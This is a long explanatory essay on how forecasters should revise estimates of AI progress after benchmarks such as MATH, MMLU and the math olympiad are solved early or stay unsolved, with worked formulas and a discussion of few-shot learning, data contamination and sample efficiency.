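| σ | Share of the surprise attributed to pace | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| ln 1.5 | 75% | 2.8 |
| ln 2 | 50% | 2.0 |
| ln 3 | 28% | 1.5 |
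| ln 5 | 16% | 1.2 |

The forecaster can't choose σ freely after seeing the result, because the variance of the original forecast, on the log scale, should equal τ² + σ². With τ at ln 2 and σ at ln 3, the 90% interval around an expected eight years runs from 11 months to 68 years, and a two-year wait is at the 14th percentile. Someone who published an interval of five to 12 years and later adopts a σ of ln 3 has to admit that the interval was much too narrow.

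### What the noise consists of

Misjudged difficulty is probably the largest part of σ when a benchmark is new and few people have tried it. Shortcuts, such as remembering answers from the training data, also contribute to σ.

The amount of effort a benchmark attracts can change when it is solved. Laboratories train for famous benchmarks, which brings the date forward, while an obscure one may stay unsolved because nobody is working on it. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), Charles Dillon found that some Metaculus forecasts had been too high, apparently because nobody had tried the task.

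Solution dates also depend partly on when models happen to be released. A three-month delay hardly matters if the wait is eight years, but it turns a six-month wait into nine months, which alone adds an error of ln 1.5 to the log of the wait. So σ should be larger for a benchmark that the forecaster expects to be solved within months.

The formula can be applied to a real case, the MATH benchmark. The median forecast in the Hypermind contest was a record of 52% in June 2025, and a system reached 50.3% in June 2022. Because a record can't fall, June 2025 was also the median date for reaching 52%. Counting from August 2021, when the contest opened, the expected wait was 47 months and the actual wait was 11, a ratio of 4.3. The contest stayed open until the end of September, according to a note in *AI forecasting one year in*, and counting from then gives waits of 45 and nine months, a ratio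 of 5. With τ at ln 2 and σ at ln 3, the estimated pace is 1.5 for the first ratio and 1.6 for the second.

The exact day of publication also matters far less when we work with waits than it did in the contest. If the 50.3% result had been published a day later, the wait would have been only 0.3% longer.

Later results allow a rough check. In 2021 Steinhardt thought the forecasters' trend was consistent with about 80% by 2028. On the logit scale, rising from 52% in mid-2025 to 80% in mid-2028 means gaining 0.44 a year. The record actually rose from 50.3% to 69.6% in the year after June 2022, a gain of 0.82. That is about 1.9 times as fast, much closer to 1.5 than to 4.3. Even 1.9 may exaggerate the general pace, since scores on a benchmark that was easier than people thought would also tend to rise faster later.

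However, the MATH result was outside the forecasters' 90% interval, so they had given a wait this short less than a 5% chance. With the values of τ and σ above, the chance is 13%. If we kept τ at ln 2 and accepted the forecasters' interval, σ would be at most about ln 1.7 and the estimated pace would be at least 2.4. If 2.4 is implausible after a single benchmark, the interval was too narrow.

### When the expected date passes

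A benchmark that is still unsolved after a time t has no actual wait to put into the formula. The probability that it lasts longer than t at a given pace, called a censored likelihood, is:

P(A > t given m) = Φ((ln(E / t) − ln m) / σ)

Suppose a benchmark with an expected wait of eight years is still unsolved after eight. The probability of this is 74% if progress runs at half the expected pace and 26% if it runs at twice the expected pace. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.8 in favour of the slower pace.

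Averaging over all possible paces gives a new estimate. In the table, τ is still ln 2 and σ is ln 3.

| Years since the forecast | Estimated pace if solved at that point | Estimated pace if still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The estimated rate of progress is lower if a benchmark is still unsolved on a given date than if it is solved on that date, because an unsolved benchmark could last many more years. Even if the forecaster expected a benchmark to last eight years, two years without a solution is slight evidence of slow progress.

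The expected updates cancel here too. The benchmark had a 14.3% chance of being solved within two years, which would have raised ln m by 0.584 on average. That is more than the increase for a solution at exactly two years, because some solutions would have come within months. The benchmark had an 85.7% chance of remaining unsolved, which lowers ln m by 0.097. Weighted by probability, the increase and the decrease are each about 0.083.

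Forecasters who ignore unsolved benchmarks see only the revisions toward faster progress. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast and five of those six before the 25th percentile. Early events are the first to show up in any set of long-range questions, so progress looks much faster than expected when judged from these seven alone.

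Dillon also checked how many of the 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by then. They had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance, and the probability bands he reports for these imply that between 5.75 and 8.5 should have resolved, but only four had. Another three had resolved among the 30 questions with less than a 25% chance, but he couldn't tell how many to expect there. After this check, the results no longer suggested fast progress and weakly suggested slow progress instead.

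However, a question can stay unresolved after the event it covers has happened. Dillon thought this might be true of one of the missing events. The person who wrote many of the questions also told him that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later they still hadn't been. A forecaster should confirm that somebody has tested recent models before treating the lack of a resolution as evidence.

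### Fast progress, an easy benchmark or a bad forecast

The formula attributes part of a surprise to the pace of progress and the rest to noise, based only on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Examining the benchmark afterwards can improve this split.

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by 2026, including a score above 90% on MATH. After a model scored 50.3% on MATH, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50%, but brought his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by only a few years. He had downloaded the dataset and found that a large part of it was simple problems, some of which existing mathematical software could solve. He had also learned that the old record of 6.9% came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, and that nobody had fine-tuned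 anything larger.

One of the people who had bet against Barnett replied that existing models being more capable than he had thought was itself a reason for shorter timelines. Both had a point. If the models of 2021 were already better than their scores indicated, Barnett had misjudged the starting level more than the pace. Correcting the level brings every later milestone forward by about the same amount, perhaps a year, while correcting the pace shortens every wait by the same proportion, which is a much larger change for a distant milestone.

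A forecaster can judge whether a benchmark was easy by reading a random sample of its questions, checking which ones the system still gets wrong, and finding out whether anyone had tried the best models on it before. They should do the same for benchmarks that remain unsolved after their forecast date. Otherwise hindsight is likely to make solved benchmarks look easy, and the forecaster will dismiss early solution dates as evidence of fast progress.

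How a system reached the score also affects how far a forecast should move. A former olympiad contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition warned under Christiano's post that an AI could win gold without much general ability, because programs that solve systems of equations could handle most geometry problems and five of the six problems in 2015 suited specialised software. A gold medal won that way would have been mostly evidence about the contest rather than about general ability. The 2025 result looks different. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also said the method was not narrow or specific to the task, but this is OpenAI's own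 description.

Bad calibration is visible in a forecaster's whole record, not in the result of one benchmark. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland found that almost all of his yes-or-no predictions near 0% or 100% on Metaculus had been right. His forecasts of numbers and dates were worse, because too many results landed in the extreme tails of his predicted ranges. His MATH forecast was therefore probably too narrow as well as too low.

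Misses in both directions are even clearer evidence of a calibration problem. Dillon examined 16 resolved questions about quantities, such as the number of papers on a topic. About eight results should have fallen inside the middle half of the forecast, but only two did, and the results split evenly between faster and slower progress than predicted. Forecasters with this record need a larger σ, and raising their estimate of the pace wouldn't help.

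If progress really is faster, other benchmarks should also fall early, including ones that need different skills.

### What forecasters did with the surprises of 2022

Lifland had underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU. He thought he had missed how many easy improvements were available once GPT-3 drew people to language models, and had given too little weight to how quickly earlier benchmarks were solved. SuperGLUE, for example, had lasted only about 18 months before a system beat the human score.

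In response, he moved his median date for transformative AI from around 2060 to around 2050 and his median for an olympiad gold medal from 2047 to 2033. He admitted that he had no clear method for such revisions. He adjusted by intuition, based on how surprising a result felt, without a model of which abilities AI still lacked. He suspected that very few people had a much better method.

A reader of the retrospective thought its forecast for human-level AI should move even earlier. The forecasts under discussion had all been too late, so human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than expected. The reader also argued that forecasters should rely more on how long hard technical problems usually take, because detailed views of how AI would develop had mostly been wrong. A rough dataset of past technical challenges suggested a median of about 35 years, and fast recent progress in machine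 learning was a reason to go lower. The reader was therefore puzzled by medians of 40 years.

Lifland replied that his median was now 28 years away and that a few data points shouldn't change anyone's forecast too much. He cited Dillon's analysis, which had found weak evidence that Metaculus expected too much AI progress. MATH and MMLU seemed to him more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to far outweigh that finding. The two benchmarks also overlap, so they count as fewer than two independent surprises, which strengthens the case for a small revision. However, a later list of such studies by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes the result of Dillon's analysis as weak and inconclusive.

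The formula roughly supports the size of Lifland's revision. Measured from 2022, moving his forecast from 2060 to 2050 cut the remaining time from 38 years to 28, as if progress were 1.36 times as fast as he had expected. The estimate of 1.5 from MATH alone would have moved the forecast to about 2047. This comparison favors the benchmark because it assumes the same pace for school mathematics and transformative AI, and Lifland also gave other reasons for the revision.

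His revision for the olympiad was larger, from 25 years to 11, a factor of 2.3. This makes sense because a surprise on one mathematics test is better evidence about another than about AI in general. If MATH was solved early because mathematics is easier for language models than people thought, that is noise in a forecast of general progress, but it also makes an early olympiad result more likely. Even so, the gold medal came after only three years.

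Other forecasters also gave the benchmarks a limited role. Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022, which roughly triples the odds. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth. She was unsure how much weight to give it and thought she might be giving it too little. A commenter argued that the new records on MATH and MMLU came from simple, mostly familiar techniques and an enormous amount of computing. If so, the records are better evidence of how much laboratories were willing to spend than of how quickly new ideas were appearing.

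Barnett made a larger revision in December 2022. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he put his median for transformative AI at 2047 and the single most likely date at around 2035. His reasons included his own experience with ChatGPT, a quantitative model with a median of 2037, and the possibility that companies would spend $10–100 billion on training. He also took into account that almost everyone else was shortening their timelines, after allowing for a bandwagon effect. That allowance needs to be large, because if ten forecasters all moved in response to the same MATH result, an eleventh who has already accounted for it learns very little from them.

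The same caution appears in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both well above its author's expectations, but the author didn't consider this much of an update by itself, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. Opus 4.6 then added to the evidence.

Small revisions become harder to defend when they keep going the same way. A consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so if revisions are of similar size, each should be about as likely to lengthen timelines as to shorten them. Three revisions would then all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, but six would do so only about 3% of the time. Lifland's later median for AGI, which is not quite the same milestone, was around 2031, and this suggests that his move to 2050 was too small. After a long run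 of revisions towards earlier dates, a forecaster should probably raise τ, so that the next early solution date moves the estimate of the pace further.

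## What a solution from few examples adds

Some of the noise in a solution date comes from how developers prepared the system. A team that trains a model on thousands of examples of one task may solve a benchmark years early, even if AI in general has advanced no faster than expected. If the model saw only five examples, task-specific training is a less likely explanation for the early date, so the forecaster can attribute more of the surprise to the pace of progress. This argument was fairly strong in 2020 but is weaker now, because models get so much relevant practice before anyone prompts them.

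### The argument for few examples

Finnveden made the argument in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, where he also projected how larger models would score. He thought it was very hard to tell how impressive a benchmark is. Models often solve benchmarks surprisingly quickly because they can use statistical regularities in the data, while people are tempted to assume that a machine needs the same reasoning they would use.

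Suppose a benchmark asks whether statements about a paragraph are true, and statements with the word "never" are false 55% of the time. Among 10,000 such statements, about 5,500 would be false. That is ten standard errors above an even split, so a model fine-tuned on them could easily learn the pattern. Among 100, about 55 would be false, which is only one standard error above an even split and could easily be chance.

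Finnveden therefore wouldn't have been very impressed if a fine-tuned model had reached human level on any one of GPT-3's benchmarks, but he would have been much more impressed if a single model had done so on almost all of them with at most 100 examples of each in the prompt. He had two reasons besides the regularities. The first was that GPT-3 seemed more capable in use than its scores suggested, so it probably wasn't solving the benchmarks too narrowly. The second was that a model that could do all these tasks from so few examples could probably do many others, including some with economic value, and if there were enough of those, it would hardly matter how the model did them.

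The point about GPT-3 is an impression of one model, so it doesn't help much with later ones. The point about other tasks is essentially an argument about sampling, and is more useful to a forecaster. If a model fails at 14% of the tasks in some class, it has only a 5% chance of succeeding at all 20 tasks drawn at random from it. Passing all 20 is therefore good evidence that the model can do most tasks in the class. However, researchers tend to choose benchmark tasks that are easy to score rather than drawing them at random, and Finnveden pointed out that they often keep only the questions that some language model got wrong. He also thought that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would give little direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

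### Two records from 2023

The MMLU and MATH records of June 2023 both came from GPT-4. For MMLU, researchers only put five examples in the prompt, but for MATH they trained the model further on mathematical text and its own worked solutions.

The MMLU record is better evidence of general progress, because nobody had to prepare the model separately for law, medicine and the other subjects. The MATH record shows what researchers could achieve by working on one field. But the difference is smaller than the labels suggest. By Steinhardt's estimate, about 11 of the 18 points gained on MATH came from GPT-4's size and general training, and the specialised text added nothing. A forecaster can learn more from such a breakdown, when one is available, than from the label "fine-tuned".

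In the pace-multiplier formula, the difference in preparation changes σ, the noise specific to one benchmark. The table uses the earlier illustrative case, in which τ is ln 2 and a forecaster expected a benchmark to take eight years but it took two. Both values of σ are also illustrative.

| | Fine-tuned, σ = ln 3 | Few-shot, σ = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the surprise attributed to pace | 28% | 50% |
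| Estimated pace | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% interval for the pace | 0.6 to 3.9 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Chance that progress is faster than expected | 75% | 92% |
| Estimated pace if the benchmark had taken 16 years | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The last row shows that a smaller σ also makes a late solution count for more. A forecaster who plans to give few-shot results extra weight has to do so whether the solution comes early or late.

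The few-shot solution also needs its own expected date, because the first solution by any method can't come later than the first few-shot solution and may come much earlier. If the forecaster had expected a solution by any method to take eight years and a few-shot solution to take ten, a few-shot solution after two years would be early by a factor of five. Half of that surprise on the log scale is a factor of the square root of five, which gives an estimated pace of 2.2.

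### Learning a task or recognising it

All this assumes that the examples in the prompt are most of the relevant practice the model has had. Critics doubted this from the start. In a May 2020 post, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3's score on SuperGLUE rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat as more were added. If the model had been learning the task from the prompt, we would expect more examples to help more.

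GPT-3's results on MMLU fit this criticism, since two-thirds of its advantage over guessing was there without any examples.

The arithmetic tests were even harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach that the first 49 hadn't. The last example could rule out a strange operation that looks like addition 98% of the time, but not much else. On this view, GPT-3 had probably learned arithmetic in training, and the examples only helped it "locate the task". A model that could learn a made-up arithmetic, in which the plus sign meant something else, would be far more impressive.

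In one test that came closer to this, researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down really fast, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. It apparently succeeded all six times. nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the benchmark results and wondered why the researchers had tried it so few times. Six successes are weak evidence, since a model that succeeds only 61% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all six right.

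Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised them from training, and thought the answer might vary by task. Using invented words and unscrambling letters seemed especially likely to require new learning, whereas the ability to translate must have come from training. They also found that larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. This could mean that larger models learn better from a prompt, or that they have more skills from training that a prompt can elicit.

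### Examples with the wrong answers

Putting wrong answers in a model's examples can show what the model takes from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They replaced the examples' correct labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a sentence in a sentiment task, with random ones. Scores usually fell by no more than five points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

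Some models kept 92–100% of the benefit of correctly labeled examples even when every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Using more than eight examples hardly helped, whether the labels were right or wrong.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3–16 points in most of the setups compared, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points under the usual method of prompting. So the examples helped mainly because they showed the model what kind of text to expect and what kind of answer to give.

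Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. In a broader sense the models do learn, because they adapt to the format and become more accurate. But few-shot prompting may not work at all on a task if the model didn't pick up the basic relation between inputs and labels in training. This limits Finnveden's argument about untested tasks, because success on many benchmarks would then suggest only that the model can do many other tasks it has effectively seen before. Those tasks may still include a lot of useful work.

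The experiment has limits too. Some results differed greatly from the averages, and random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentences. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, substantially lowered classification scores. They didn't test tasks with open-ended answers, and the models they used are now several generations old.

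A theoretical result also supports this. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that a model's general training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild conditions, the model can then do one of these tasks from a modest number of examples, mostly by identifying which task it is.

An illustrative calculation shows why a model needs so few examples to identify a task. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 tasks with yes-or-no answers, and each wrong task has a 50% chance of fitting any given example. On average, about one wrong task still fits after 10 examples, and about 0.001 after 20. A model that identifies tasks this way gains almost nothing from the next 30 examples, even if it could still get much better at the task itself.

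### Evidence of real learning

Wrong labels reduce accuracy much more when the model has no earlier knowledge of the task. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on an artificial classification task. Their accuracy was 78.3% with correct labels in the prompt and 49.6%, about the level of guessing, with shuffled ones. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a language model has already learned what "positive" means, while in the artificial task only the labels show which answer is right.

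Varied training can also produce an ability to handle new tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. When the training functions varied little, the models could infer only similar functions, but with enough variety they could infer any linear function. Language models train on far more varied material, so they may have gone through similar transitions, though the ability to learn any linear function is far narrower than the ability to learn any useful job.

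The distinction between learning a task and recognising one may not be very clean. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits, or groups of components that carry out a computation together, that let small models use examples in different ways. The mechanism for recognising a familiar task can sometimes handle new tasks too, though under much stricter conditions than one that calculates statistics from the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li and Campbell, 2025) found that, in language models, information about the type of task was present throughout the prompt, but a fuller representation, which could transfer the task to another copy of the model, appeared only at certain tokens. These findings suggest that a few-shot score can reflect both learning and recognition.

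Training can even override the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports a test in which models were told that an invented person, Cxx1h, lives in the invented city of Kjheergg, and were then asked where Cxx1h lives. The original model gave the right city with near certainty. A fine-tuned version gave it a probability of only about 16% and gave another city 64%, although it followed the prompt in some other cases. A model's answer therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the examples in its prompt.

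### Practice hidden in the training data

A forecaster usually can't tell how much a model has been trained on a task. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for signs of such training in 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3. They distinguish task contamination, where the training data includes examples of the same task, from cases where it includes the test questions themselves. A model with task contamination may not have been trained on the test questions, but its score is no longer a meaningful few-shot result.

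One study compared results on classification datasets released before and after developers had collected each model's training data. On the older datasets, the models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. The accuracy of fine-tuned models showed no relation to a dataset's age, so the newer datasets weren't simply harder.

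Their search for examples in the training data is less convincing. They found 33 examples of one task in the data used to fine-tune Vicuna, an open model. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on that task than the model it was built from. But a similar model, Alpaca, gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples, and Vicuna lost 23.2 points on another. Since scores can change this much without any examples, a gain of ten points is weak evidence that the examples helped. The comparison by date is better evidence, although it concerns models far weaker than today's.

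Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, testing 56 open models on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about seven points higher than older ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gap was 19 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar data. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, they recreated gaps of roughly the original size.

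The practice seems to have improved the models' handling of multiple-choice questions more than their knowledge. On ARC, a set of science questions, newer models had no advantage when the test measured which answer they gave the highest probability as a continuation of the text. They had a 12-point advantage when the options were listed and they had to choose a letter. On MMLU, switching from choosing letters to comparing the probabilities of answers cut their advantage from about seven points to less than one. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats.

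The few-shot rule did not reveal the difference in preparation between these models, because they all got the same five examples. Fine-tuning them equally gave a fairer comparison, and it made the apparent progress since November 2023 about five to six times smaller. The paper measures progress by how far new models raised the best score available at each level of compute.

Training on practice examples can also move a solution date. With 64,000 of them, models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 6 × 10²⁰ training operations instead of 10²², or roughly 17 times less compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, models would reach that point about two years earlier. The date for a 90% threshold could move much less, since practice helps most when a model has the relevant knowledge but can't yet handle the format.

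Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such training cheating and expect it to become more common. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

GPT-4 may also have had some of this multiple-choice practice. But subtracting seven points from its 86.4% on MMLU would still leave 79.4%, well above Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5%. This check is rough because the seven points are an average for open models, but it suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the surprise on MMLU.

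### When models practise whole classes of tasks

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model may have practised thousands of programming problems before being tested on a programming benchmark. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath normally provide a problem and no solved examples, so nearly every system counts as zero-shot on them. The zero-shot label no longer distinguishes a model with a great deal of relevant practice from one with hardly any.

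Checks for contamination don't solve this, because they look for overlap with particular questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. Even a check this thorough, which helps to rule out memorised problems, can miss a training task that exercises exactly the skill the benchmark measures.

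A stricter rule would limit practice in training as well as examples in the prompt. The Metaculus question, for example, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Another option is to test models on material they are unlikely to have seen. *From Context to Skills* (2026) does this with tasks whose correct answers depend on a document supplied with the question, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also uses unfamiliar tasks. A model may still have practised working out unfamiliar rules in general, but that skill would also be useful outside the benchmark.

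A solution that depended on heavy practice is still evidence of progress, because it shows that AI can master a class of tasks once someone has created enough practice problems and a reliable way to check the answers. AI may soon master other classes of tasks that have both, but tasks that are hard to score could take much longer. If the same model also does well on kinds of task it hasn't practised, Finnveden's point about untested tasks applies almost as strongly as it did originally.

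### How much extra weight to give

A few questions can help a forecaster decide whether a few-shot result deserves a smaller σ:

- **Did the developer train the model on this kind of task?** If the developer doesn't say and the benchmark is famous, the forecaster should assume that it did.
- **Does the score hold up in another format?** A large drop when multiple-choice questions become open questions suggests practice with the format, though some drop is normal because the model can no longer guess.
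- **Do the examples matter?** If the score is nearly the same without them, the model already had the skill, and the result shows little about how quickly it learns. Changing the rules of the task in the examples is a better test, because the model can't rely on what it knew before.
- **Does the model do equally well on new questions?** Questions written after the training data was collected can reveal memorisation, but they can't rule out practice on similar ones.
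- **How many unrelated benchmarks can the same model solve?** Success across many fields without separate preparation is harder to explain by practice on one kind of task.

The answers will often be incomplete. In the eight-year example, a forecaster might think there is an even chance that σ should be ln 2 for the few-shot result, and otherwise use ln 3. Averaging the two cases gives an estimated pace of about 1.7, between the 1.5 for a fine-tuned solution and the 2.0 for a convincing few-shot one. If the forecaster later learns that the developer trained the model heavily on the same kind of task, σ should go back to ln 3, however few examples were in the prompt.

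## Measuring how sample efficiency has changed

A few-shot result shows how few examples one system needed at one time. To tell whether AI is getting better at learning, a forecaster needs to know how many examples the best system needed over time to reach a fixed score (its sample efficiency), and by what factor that number fell each year.

### From scores to a yearly factor

Suppose the best system of 2022 needed 8,000 labelled letters to sort a company's mail with 80% accuracy, and the best system of 2026 needs 500. The number fell 16-fold in four years, an average factor of two a year. If a forecaster expected a factor of 1.5 a year, the pace multiplier is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7, meaning that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as expected. If the trend continues, ten letters will be enough in another 5.6 years.

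Test results rarely match the chosen score exactly, so the forecaster usually has to interpolate. If a system scores 70% with 100 examples and 85% with 1,000, and its score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, it reaches 80% with about 460 examples.

Most published histories fix the number of examples and track the score, which shows when a benchmark was solved but not by what factor sample efficiency improved each year. If the best score with 100 examples rises from 50% to 70%, the forecaster must also find out how many examples the older system would have needed to reach 70%. If it would have needed 1,000, sample efficiency improved tenfold.

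### Examples, actions and earlier training

A "sample" can be an example of the task, an action in a game, or a piece of pretraining data. Claims that a system learns from very little data are often based on counting only one of these.

| Benchmark | Examples of the task | Attempts or actions | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | One drawing of a character | One answer | Drawings from other alphabets |
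| miniImageNet | One photograph of each kind of object | One answer | 38,400 photographs of other kinds |
| Atari 100k | None | 100,000 actions per game | Usually none |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | About three | Two answers | No limit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None | Compared with people's | No limit |

Measured sample efficiency can depend heavily on whether self-play games count as samples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without seeing any human games, so it looks perfectly efficient if we count only outside examples. But it played millions of games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

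François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to account for these head starts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can raise it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

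Chollet's rule for a fair comparison is to choose a level of skill that both systems can reach, make sure they start with similar knowledge, and see which one needs less experience to get there. For comparisons with people, he proposed tasks that require only knowledge humans seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some of them pursue goals, and that small quantities can be added. Neither the system nor its developers should know the tasks in advance, and the benchmark should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will.

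Chollet didn't claim that this was the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it, which is all a forecaster needs. A more important objection for forecasting, from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that a benchmark built on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

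### Characters, photographs and two hours of play

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In its best-known test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum found that people chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and their program did 3.3% of the time.

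In 2015, a program matched humans at learning handwritten characters from one example. But it had built-in knowledge of how pen strokes combine into characters, so its result was only weak evidence about learning in general.

miniImageNet is harder. A system typically sees one photograph of each of five kinds of object and then has to sort new photographs, where guessing gives 20%. The first published results, in 2016, were below 50%. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters gave a median of 91% for the best one-shot score in December 2026, with half the probability between 89% and 93.7%. The question excludes models trained on extra data. Without that rule, "one-shot" would mean little, because a model trained on photographs from the web has probably seen most of the supposedly new objects.

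Atari 100k gives a program about two hours of play in each of 26 video games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) reported that its system, EfficientZero, beat the human score on the median game. EfficientZero also roughly matched DQN, a system from 2015, with 500 times less play, so the amount of play needed to reach DQN's level fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) covered more systems, using published training curves to find how much play each one needed to reach a given score. On Atari games, the amount of play needed halved every 10 to 18 months, so sample efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 per year.

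These are probably the cleanest histories of sample efficiency, because the programs began with no training on other data. But their developers knew the games and could tune the algorithms to them.

### The words a child hears

Language models look very inefficient when we compare the amount of text they train on with the number of words a child hears. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words at the 1.4 tokens per word given in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. PaLM 2 trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to a leak, or about 2.6 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 therefore trained on at least 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age, and PaLM 2 on at least 26,000 times as many.

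Those numbers can't show that sample efficiency got worse between the two models. Developers used more text because it was available and produced better models, and nobody had asked how little text a model would need to match GPT-3's scores.

The BabyLM competition comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. Since 2023, teams have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The best early entries did about as well on some grammar tests as models trained on trillions of words, though grammar is only a small part of what large models learn. In 2025 the organisers also limited how many times a model could go through its text, because repetition uses more computing power to make up for having less data.

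Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how extra computing can make up for limited data in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and allowed any amount of computing. They estimated that using stronger safeguards against memorisation, training larger models and combining several models would match their baseline method with about a fifth of the data. A gain like this could come quickly once good text runs short, because until then developers have little reason to pay for the extra computing.

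### Was GPT-3 already efficient?

In 2021, AI forecasters debated whether neural networks still needed far more data than humans, as was usually claimed. A person who reads ten hours a week for 20 years takes in about 300 million tokens, a thousandth of the number GPT-3 was trained on. Yet once trained, GPT-3 seemed to pick up a new text task from a few examples about as easily as a person does. One proposed answer was that total sample efficiency, counting all the training data, was poor, but efficiency on the next task was good.

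The opposing side thought the totals were unfair to GPT-3, because people also learn from everything they see and hear. One estimate is that the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 20 years of 16-hour days. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, at 16 bits each, contain at most 5 × 10¹² bits. By this count, a 20-year-old has received almost 900 times as much data as GPT-3.

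But if sight counts as training data, then everything people learn from it, including walking and cooking, should count as results, and GPT-3 could do none of that. Another argument for neural networks was that the brain is perhaps a thousand times larger than GPT-3, and larger networks need fewer examples. A network that size might be as sample-efficient as a person, but nobody had trained one.

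Participants also looked at how often a fact had to appear in GPT-3's training text for the model to remember it. GPT-3 recognised several AI researchers whose names got about 10,000 hits in a web search, but not an Estonian politician whose name got 33,000. Search hits are a poor measure of how often a name appeared in the training text, which may have contained a lot about AI. Other researchers had shown that language models could reproduce some strings that appeared in only one training document, though usually more than once in it. Remembering a string is much easier than learning a skill, so these results don't establish how many examples a model needs to learn a skill.

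Sample efficiency on the next task helps predict results on few-shot benchmarks. Total sample efficiency matters more for forecasting progress in fields with little data and no related field to draw data from.

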